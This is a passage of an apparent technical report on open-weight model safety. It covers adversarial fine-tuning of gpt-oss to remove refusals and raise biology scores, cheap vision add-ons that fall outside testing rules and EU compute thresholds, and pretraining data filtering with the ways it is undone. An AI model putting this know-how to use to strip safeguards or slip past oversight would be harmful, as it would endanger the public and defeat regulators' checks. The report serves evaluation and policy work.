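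On a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, the shipped model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the model retrained on biology passed the approximate expert score of 20%. A tester who saw only the zero could not have told how much the model knew. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level.

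The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by no more than chance could explain, and without hints every version failed in all five simulated networks. The shipped model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The retrained model had a browser, but in 74% of attempts it didn't try to use it.

These results make it hard to justify using the same safety margin in every field. Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. A margin large enough for the biology result would be far too cautious for hacking. Worst-case training gives the developer at least some evidence for setting a different margin in each field.

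OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. Strictly speaking, such simulated attacks only raise the lower bound on $s^*(B)$, since another attacker might have better data or methods, although Tse and colleagues describe them as giving "tighter upper bounds" on what others could extract. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that further pretraining might have added more capability.

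OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their finding that releasing it added little risk. But they warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which would look alarming.

The study did not test gpt-oss with added image input. OpenAI's usual tests include virology questions with pictures, but Wallace and colleagues replaced these with 101 text-only questions because gpt-oss takes only text. The attacker they imagined could easily have afforded to add image input. Outside developers have added it to the smaller gpt-oss model, one of them for about $20.

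Image input might not have changed OpenAI's conclusion. The o3 model accepts images, did better than the retrained gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and still fell below the High level. But this is an inference from a different model, and worst-case training is meant to make such inferences unnecessary.

*Open Technical Problems* found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Reflection AI's later report on Beam describes tests with web search and with hostile instructions, but no test of a version fine-tuned for harm, even though the company recommends Beam as a base for further training.

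### A virology test without its pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test illustrates what a text-only score leaves out. Its questions cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses but avoid explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others, so random guessing almost never works on the longer lists.

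The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image. Reflection AI used only the other 107 to compare Beam with 12 other models. It gave the same text-only questions to Kimi K3, which does accept images. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, also uses a text-only subset of 101 questions.

GLM-5.2 came first in Reflection AI's comparison, answering about 60 of the 107 text questions correctly (56.4%), against 21.1% for human experts on the same questions. If a version with vision did equally well on the text questions, its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 22%, with every image question wrong, to 83%, with every one right. Reflection AI says clearly that its results apply only to the text questions, but a reader who sees a score labelled "virology" could easily forget that.

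The missing questions may matter most for beginners. An experienced virologist can describe a failed experiment in words, but a beginner may not know which details are important. A model that accepts photographs could help the beginner identify them.

In a trial run by Reflection AI, 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. But the trial took place entirely on paper, and Reflection AI notes that it did not measure laboratory skill or troubleshooting. So neither the trial nor the text-only score covers the help a model could give with practical work it sees through a camera.

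It is hard to guess how well GLM-5.2 would do on the missing questions. With Baseten's projector, it answered many college-level questions about images but did poorly on most tests of precise visual comparison, and questions about laboratory pictures may require both abilities. Running the 172 questions three times with the images and three times without would take about a thousand answers, which is little work compared with the rest of a safety assessment.

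### What triggers a new test

A rule for repeating safety tests has to specify which changes to a model require a new test. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, based this on the amount of training. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness framework* summarises the rule as testing "at least every 2x increase in effective training compute", using models fine-tuned for dangerous abilities.

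That rule would have covered the Kimi team's method of adding vision, which roughly doubled the number of training tokens, but not Baseten's. The first stage of Baseten's training took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what GLM-5.2 would need for one trillion tokens of pretraining. The amount of computation is a reasonable guide to how much a developer has improved a model in general, but a very poor guide to whether the model can now process images.

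Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at GLM-5.2's developer Z.ai, propose a broader rule that developers should repeat the relevant tests "whenever a material change occurs in training data, post-training methods, model architecture", and when the model's tools, abilities as an agent or form of release change. Attaching a vision encoder arguably changes the architecture. But neither this list nor the eight kinds of tampering includes new kinds of input, so a developer could follow the framework carefully and still overlook them.

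It is also unclear who should test a model when someone other than its developer changes it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers models "that OpenAI has deployed externally" and some internal uses. If an outsider adds vision to gpt-oss, OpenAI has not deployed the resulting model.

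According to the European Commission, EU law requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", including adversarial testing, whether or not the weights are open. Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Beam's pretraining used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the 6ND estimate, though its unusually large reinforcement-learning run could take the total past the threshold. Someone who adds vision to a model becomes its provider only after a great deal of further training, so additions that need little training will rarely create a duty to test.

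OpenAI has also had to decide whether an earlier safety result still applies to new models. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to create gpt-oss-safeguard, models that sort content according to a written policy. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* concludes that the earlier worst-case study still holds because OpenAI trained the new models "without any additional biological or cybersecurity data".

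That is sensible for a model that still reads only text and has learned nothing new about either subject. The same reasoning would fail for added vision, because a projector trained on ordinary photographs, with no biological data, can let a model apply biology it already knows to a picture of an experiment.

### Better pictures from a less safe model

Evidence from image generators suggests that a modified model can have a safety problem without working badly in general, so a developer might not notice it. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied 11 methods for stopping Stable Diffusion, a family of open text-to-image models, from producing harmful images. They fine-tuned each protected model on harmless pictures with captions, then tested it again with harmful requests.

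Image quality improved with all 11 methods, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before. Meanwhile, many of the models became more willing to produce harmful images. The table shows how well four of the methods held up after fine-tuning on different kinds of harmless data (higher is better):

| Safety method | General pictures | Non-English captions | Art and medical pictures |
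|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

Nine of the 11 methods held up worse after training with non-English captions than after training on general pictures. Adapting a generator to a new language is an innocent change, so a developer's good intentions don't justify skipping the safety tests.

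The size of the damage is harder to establish. Alam and colleagues define their score as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the increase in harmful output, in percentage points. By this formula, a model that hasn't changed scores 0.5. But one method, SalUn, scored 1.000 after LoRA training, which would require harmful output to fall by more than seven points from a starting level of 0.2%. The published formula therefore can't have produced the published scores. They make sense if the real formula is twice as large, so that 1 means no change. In that case, even FMN's 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only about 2.5 points, and the "safety collapse" that the paper describes looks less dramatic.

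Image generators also differ from language models that learn to refuse, and all of this fine-tuning changed the models' weights. The results are still good evidence that a developer can't infer a model's safety from its quality, but weaker evidence of how much safety a language model loses when someone adds vision.

### A worked example with GLM-5.2

Suppose a tester has Reflection AI's results for the text-only GLM-5.2. Besides its virology score, it got 77.5% on a test of chemical knowledge related to weapons, and it refused or redirected 57.0% of harmful requests about biological weapons. The tester wants to know which results remain useful after someone adds another kind of input:

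| Cheap addition | Results that remain useful | Tests to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Images through a projector, with GLM-5.2 frozen | all results on text prompts | hazard questions with images, refusals with images, hidden instructions in images |
| Images, with LoRA training of GLM-5.2 | knowledge scores, as a rough guide | the same image tests, plus refusals and a sample of knowledge questions in text |
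| Images described by a second model | all results for GLM-5.2 alone | hazard questions with images and refusals, using both models together |
| Speech through a transcript | nearly all text results | refusals of transcribed requests |
| Another language through translation | text results in the language GLM-5.2 receives | hazard questions and refusals, including the translation step |
| Another language through continued pretraining | knowledge scores, as a rough guide | refusals in old and new languages, hazard questions in the new one |

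In the first case, the text results carry over exactly because GLM-5.2's weights stay the same. The tester doesn't need to repeat the chemistry test and can treat the 77.5% score as a measure of the new version's knowledge too. Separate tests are needed for what the model can do with pictures and for how it handles instructions hidden in them, since an agent that reads screenshots or photographs can encounter commands there as well as in emails and web pages.

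The image tests should allow for some further training, since Lee and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to greatly improve a model at a single visual task. A low score with whatever projector is available may only mean that nobody has trained the projector on the right kind of picture. Training it first on ordinary laboratory photographs would give a better estimate of what GLM-5.2 could do.

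The tester has to choose a sample of languages. It should include some rare ones, even though the gaps between languages in the national AI institutes' joint test were fairly small, because some models refuse far less often in rare languages than in common ones. People who read those languages should check the answers, as they did in the institutes' exercise.

How much effort to put into testing refusals depends on whom the tester is worried about. Someone with GLM-5.2's weights and the skill to fine-tune them can probably remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the 57.0% offers little protection against that person. To estimate the worst case, the tester should remove the refusals first and put most of the effort into the hazard questions with images. Refusals matter much more for people who download a vision version and use it unchanged, so someone needs to test that version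 with images.

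## Removing training data to keep a capability out

Data filtering means deleting documents on a subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. GLM-5.2's developer could have done this for weapons-related chemistry. Now that anyone can download the weights, testers can find out how much the model knows about the subject, but they can't take that knowledge back. Filtering assumes that a model's training data determines what it can do, and the ease of adding vision to GLM-5.2 seems to count against that assumption.

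### The evidence that data set the scope

The best way to test the assumption is to train two models identically except for their text, so that any large difference between them must come from the text. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from a corpus of educational web pages and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Compared with an unfiltered model, they did slightly worse in biology and about as well in other subjects.

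Rathi and Radford express the gap as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. With the strongest filter, the slowdown was more than 7,000, so the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

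Filtering has a similar effect on models that learn from protein sequences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved on both viral and other proteins. The filtered ones improved 99% as much on other proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. When the researchers removed proteins from only some groups of viruses, a 650-million-parameter model's predictions got worse mostly for those groups.

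The gap left by filtering has so far grown with model size, even though a larger model might be expected to work out more of the missing material from what it does know. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as size increased. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones also learn details found only in documents on the subject.

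### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one of the best-documented filters in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted a model without certain biological knowledge, which they chose as a fairly harmless stand-in for information that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. This produced a list of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project. Software then searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was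 to be about the unwanted subject, and the filter deleted those that scored above a chosen threshold.

Searching for words takes little computation and the classifier only had to process a tenth of the documents, so filtering added less than 1% to the total. Most of the computation goes into pretraining a model from scratch on the remaining documents, which the developer has to do because filtering can't remove anything from an existing model.

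The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. Recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and precision is the share of deleted documents that were relevant. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 44% precision at 98% recall for its classifier. In a corpus of a million documents, 40,000 of them relevant, a filter with those rates would catch 39,200 relevant documents, miss 800, and delete about 50,000 harmless ones.

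### What happened to the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. To keep the filtered models at 550 billion tokens, they repeated some of the remaining text.

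The standard test for this kind of knowledge is multiple-choice, and a model can get 46% right by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

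For comparison, the researchers took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes harmful material. At first it worked about as well as filtering. But further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking and had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood.

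This is still only about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues admit that it "is not a very large amount", and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the GPU time to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. Suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their original creators more than $200,000, but this expense protects a model only until somebody publishes a similar collection.

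Other filters have achieved less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Their model kept its useful abilities, but it lost only about a third of its margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge.

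### Filtering single tokens

Filtering is difficult partly because useful and unwanted text often appear in the same document. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention the bacteria that cause food poisoning. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either leave in the text about bacteria or remove the text about vegetables along with it.

Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to flag tokens based on their context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In some runs, the flagged tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In others, a placeholder replaced them. The placeholder method produced the 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also reduced the model's biology ability less than filtering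 documents did.

Restoring the ability is much easier than a 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. The slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns from filtered web pages, but someone restoring the ability would use medical papers, from which models learn far faster. For the largest models, matching the unfiltered model's performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after the placeholder method as after a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after unlearning. That advantage is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. The models, methods and tests all differed, so it is unclear how far document filtering outperforms post-training safeguards.

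A model that knows nothing about a subject may still try to answer questions about it. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Developers might therefore want the model to refuse such questions, but some researchers have worried that a model must understand a subject to recognise what to refuse. After identical refusal training, the models with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase on ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes it easy to recognise what to refuse because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

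### Training against the removed text

In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried training their models on deliberately false biology. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

A simpler idea worked better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the deleted documents as negative examples during pretraining. In simplified form, their method alternates between two updates to the weights $\theta$:

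$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error on each kind of text, $\nabla L$ is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases this error fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The left-hand update is ordinary training, which reduces the error on the text that passed the filter. After every 50 such steps, the right-hand update makes the model worse at predicting the removed text. The constant $c$ sets the strength of this second update.

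Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus and trained against the most medical quarter of that. They then trained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
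|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the requirement to about twenty times that of document filtering alone. It barely affected performance on general text and harmed performance on biology only slightly more than filtering alone did. The advantage grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model and pretrained each model only once.

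Even after a twentyfold increase, two million tokens is very little, about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered level. The result is less interesting as a working safeguard than as evidence that pretraining can make a subject harder to learn later.

The figures for document filtering alone look too low to measure the relearning of medical knowledge. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, too short to cover much of medicine. Part of what the models regained must have been the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which lower the prediction error without adding many facts. This may also be why the amounts are so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training and tested the models on medical questions, the token-filtered models ended up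 level with the document-filtered ones, but the suppressed models stayed behind them to the end.

### Connecting knowledge and supplying it

It is tempting to say that adding vision is cheap and restoring filtered knowledge is expensive. The computation doesn't bear this out. Running 305 million tokens through a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 6ND estimate, slightly less than the first stage of Baseten's work on GLM-5.2. The two jobs differ in what the new data have to contain:

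| | Images for GLM-5.2 | Chichewa for Gemma 3 | Filtered biology for the *Deep Ignorance* models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | 66,000 images with questions and answers | 433 million tokens, a third of them English | 305 million tokens, counting repeats |
| Computation | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| What the data must cover | a varied sample of pictures | the words and grammar of Chichewa | the missing facts themselves |

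Baseten's projector learned a general translation between the encoder and GLM-5.2 that worked even for people missing from the projector's training data, such as Stephen Hawking.

No such shortcut exists for a fact that none of the parts contain. If someone had deleted every mention of Hawking from the training data of both GLM-5.2 and the encoder, training the projector on more photographs of other physicists would not have produced his name. In Donoway and colleagues' terms, training the projector mostly elicits what the models already contain, while restoring filtered facts means teaching them.

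So a small projector can greatly widen the inputs a model accepts without weakening the evidence that its factual knowledge comes from its training data. Researchers could test this explanation by taking a model trained without medical text and an otherwise identical unfiltered model, attaching the same encoder to both, and training both projectors on the same everyday photographs. If the explanation is right, both models should recognise a bicycle equally well, but only the unfiltered one should be able to explain an X-ray. They would need to choose the encoder carefully, because one trained on medical captions might bring back some of the knowledge that filtering had removed. O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models, so their results don't test this prediction.

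### Facts in the prompt

A prompt can also supply the facts that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could still read a passage and use it, which models also learn to do from other text.

This fits the explanation, but it is a serious weakness in the safeguard, because an agent with a search tool can look up what the filter removed. If the model also accepts images, a photograph of a printed page would presumably work too. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with such a tool could read the sources without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact, but less convincing for a capable agent that can find fifty papers and work out how they fit together.

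Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the abstracts, so it complements data filtering. Further training and access to the abstracts together defeated every defence in the study. A filtered model's ability to use material it is given is a weakness, but it can even be useful if the model stays on its developer's servers, since the developer could connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only.

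### Skills that many kinds of text teach

Filtering works best when a small, recognisable set of documents is the only source of an ability. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model built by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, shows what happens when this isn't the case. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931, so its training data contained nothing about digital computers. The developers gave it a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. One task was to write the decoding half of a simple cipher after seeing the encoding half.

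*Introducing talkie* reports that Talkie solved some of these Python tasks but did far worse than models trained on web pages. The examples in the prompt showed it a little Python, and training on older books and journals had taught it to continue a pattern. Removing every document about computing made the model a very poor programmer but did not eliminate the skill.

The protein models had a similar reserve of general skill. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. Part of the missing ability therefore came back without any of the removed data. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained better than the filtered one.

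Visual perception is even harder to filter out, because the part a model learns from text has no single source and comes mostly from broad, varied writing. To make a language model useless with images, a developer would have to delete so much text that the model would be useless with text too. Roland and colleagues warn of the same problem for dangerous abilities that overlap heavily with valuable ones, because there may be no method that can separate the two cleanly.

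O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering suits precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not tendencies such as attitudes or manners, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

### What the filter misses

Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Filters that classify whole documents would have trouble catching such phrases, and a model can learn from surprisingly few of them.

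Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering worked well when it caught every Spanish story, but when it missed even a small percentage, the model's Spanish improved quickly. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so that their filter couldn't remove any unwanted text from that half. The filtered models did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training.

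Both groups have tried to make such misses less harmful. Their methods reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, direct what the model learns from labelled examples into that part, and delete it after training. Unlabelled text on the same subject then tends to change the reserved part too. In one of Shilov and colleagues' runs, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the rest of the network only as much as 965,000 tokens normally would. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the 85% figure fell to 60%. Shilov and colleagues' method also made the model learn everything else more slowly, a loss equivalent to about 5% of the computation when they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

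A developer can also lower the filter's threshold, which removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work this way if the model is large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining text, though general performance drops somewhat.

A filter that uses a list of English terms will miss a Russian paper on the same subject, and a model can learn some facts in one language and use them in another. A filter for a multilingual model would therefore need to cover every language in which the facts appear in the corpus.

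### Models a hundred times larger

The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Several studies found that filtering removes more of a capability as models grow, but none tested a model close in size to the leading ones.

Larger models also learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford note that the trend could reverse if these models began to learn a subject from the few documents that the filter misses. They point out that someone has to label the data, and that their own labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the most capable model in the world couldn't get labels this way, because there would be no better model to provide them.

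Studies conflict on whether larger models need proportionally more or less training to recover a filtered capability. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens. Among the protein models, the share rose with size, though even the largest model needed less than $80 of GPU time. It is also unclear how reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of the training of leading models, affects a gap left by filtering.

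Companies with large enough models could answer some of these questions. OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Yet when OpenAI researchers later trained the larger gpt-oss model on biology and gave it a web browser, it exceeded the approximate expert score on one test. The filter may have kept that score from being much higher or made no difference, and nobody outside the company can tell without an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained to Fortune that the large developers are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

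## Restricting access by modality, territory or training compute

A developer has to filter training data before building a model, but a company or government can still limit who may use the model afterward. Several such limits classify models by modality (the kinds of input or output they handle) or by training compute, and depend on each model staying in its category. But three weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b as a text-only model, Shanghai AI Laboratory released a version that accepts images.

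### Meta's European clause

In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, which includes two small text-only models and two larger ones that also accept images. Developers have to agree to an acceptable use policy, which appears in full in Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*. The policy does not license the multimodal models to people domiciled in the European Union or companies based mainly there, but it places no such restriction on the text-only models. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for download, blocked the vision models in the EU but not the text-only ones.

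The restriction exempts end users of products that contain the models. Firms based in the EU may not build such products, but Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a firm based elsewhere may build them, sell them in the EU, and even have developers in its EU office do the work. People in Lyon can therefore use an American company's app built on Llama's vision models, but a start-up in Lyon can't build the same app. Someone who lives in the EU but works for a non-EU company may use the models at work but not for personal projects.

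Meta attributed this to "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", not to any danger of image input. According to Axios' *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, the dispute was about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and not the AI Act. Meta had wanted to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts but had been under an order to pause since June 2024. It still planned to release the multimodal models in the United Kingdom, where the law is nearly identical, and to offer a larger text-only Llama in the EU. Data protection law covers names in text as well as faces in photographs, so the law alone doesn't explain why Meta withheld the multimodal models but not the text-only one.

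The clause is still a useful test of whether a company can keep image input out of a territory where it supplies a text model.

### The text model underneath

Meta built the restricted models from unrestricted ones. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes how the company connected an image encoder to finished Llama 3.1 text models through new cross-attention layers, the method that Flamingo had introduced. Meta trained the encoder and the new layers on 6 billion image-text pairs but left the language model's weights unchanged, so that developers could swap in the vision model without losing any text ability.

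EU developers may therefore use the 8-billion-parameter language model inside the smaller vision model, but not its other parameters, which number about 2.6 billion. They can build their own replacement for the missing part. Researchers at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy did so with LLaVA-MORE, which attaches an image encoder to the text-only Llama 3.1 8B using LLaVA's two-stage recipe. They released it in August 2024, before Meta released its own vision models.

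The licence appears to allow developers to add image input to a text-only Llama model, because its clause on multimodal models covers only those that Meta includes in Llama. The policy also forbids developers to "enable functionality disabled by Meta", but a text-only model has no image input for Meta to disable. Meta also openly allows developers to add languages by fine-tuning the models, although it officially supports only eight for text and only English for questions about images.

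EU developers mainly lost access to the work that Meta had already done. Training the vision part of the smaller model took about 246,000 H100 GPU-hours, or some $740,000 at $3 an hour. That is 35,000 times as many GPU-hours as the $20 project on gpt-oss-20b, which ran on slower chips. A European company that wanted comparable quality would have had to spend a lot more than $20 or use another developer's vision model.

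Meta kept the clause in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), but it had trained Llama 4 on text and images together. Every model it released in that family accepts images, and none has a separate text-only version underneath. The same wording that had withheld an add-on now withheld the entire model, including its ability to handle text. Users can easily avoid a restriction on modality when the developer added vision late, but including vision from the start makes the restriction harder to avoid and extends it to much more than vision.

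### Classifying models by what they produce

The EU's own rules also refer to modality, but to the modality of a model's output. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft set the figure at 10²² and did not mention output, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

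The Commission gives language this role on the grounds that a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality makes such a wide range of abilities possible. This fits what happened when developers added vision to text models. GLM-5.2 could answer many college-level questions about images because it already had the knowledge and reasoning ability.

But the test doesn't depend on what kinds of input a model accepts. GLM-5.2 generated text before Baseten added vision and still does, so its classification is the same. Elsewhere, the Commission says that developers who want the lighter rules for open-source models must publish which kinds of input their models accept, and that those who dispute a classification as high-risk to society (the Act calls this "systemic risk") should include the same information. A change in input can therefore change a model's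 documentation without creating any new duty.

Both parts of the test allow exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, whereas a smaller model can be if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and uses it largely because developers can estimate it easily. It says it will keep looking for other measures and may take benchmark scores into account in future.

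### One third of the original compute

The AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible when someone modifies another company's model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. To fill this gap, the Commission takes the view that an outsider becomes the provider of a modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

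Someone who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should instead use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

The $20 project on gpt-oss-20b comes nowhere near the lower of these. It took about seven hours on one A100, which can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training:

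$$7 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{18} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{23}}{3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22}$$

The threshold is about 4,200 times larger. Running at top speed, the same GPU would need almost three and a half years to reach it. Real training is slower, so the true gap is wider. Finding out the original model's training compute would not give the developer a lower threshold, because a third of the compute of any model above 10²³ is at least as much as the fallback.

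More ambitious projects also fall below it:

| Further training | Operations | Compared with 3.3 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Vision for gpt-oss-20b, weekend project | at most 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1/4,200 |
| Vision for GLM-5.2, Baseten's first stage | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/1,700 |
| Chichewa for Gemma 3 4B | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/800 |
| Vision for gpt-oss-20b, InternVL3.5 | about 9 × 10²¹ | about 1/4 |
| Joint training of Kimi K2.5 | about 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 87 times as much |

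InternVL3.5 is the clearest case, because its developers updated every weight in gpt-oss-20b with only about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the lowest possible threshold. Only the Kimi team's run in the table exceeds that threshold, and the team was modifying its own model. The European Commission treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the one-third rule doesn't apply to that run.

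The Commission made the threshold relative so that people who modify large models and people who modify small ones get equal treatment. Suppose that both the original training and the modification update all $N$ weights, on $D_{\text{orig}}$ and $D_{\text{mod}}$ tokens respectively. By the 6ND estimate, the condition is

$$6ND_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,(6ND_{\text{orig}}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,D_{\text{orig}}$$

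The limit in tokens doesn't depend on the model's size, as the Commission intended, but it rises with the length of the original training. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so someone could train it on about 670 billion more before exceeding the limit. For Llama 3 8B, which is almost the same size but was trained on 15 trillion, the limit is 5 trillion. Ruthardt and colleagues found that better language models gain more from the same images, so the rule may be most lenient for the models in which a given amount of added training achieves the most.

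### Why the Commission set the bar so high

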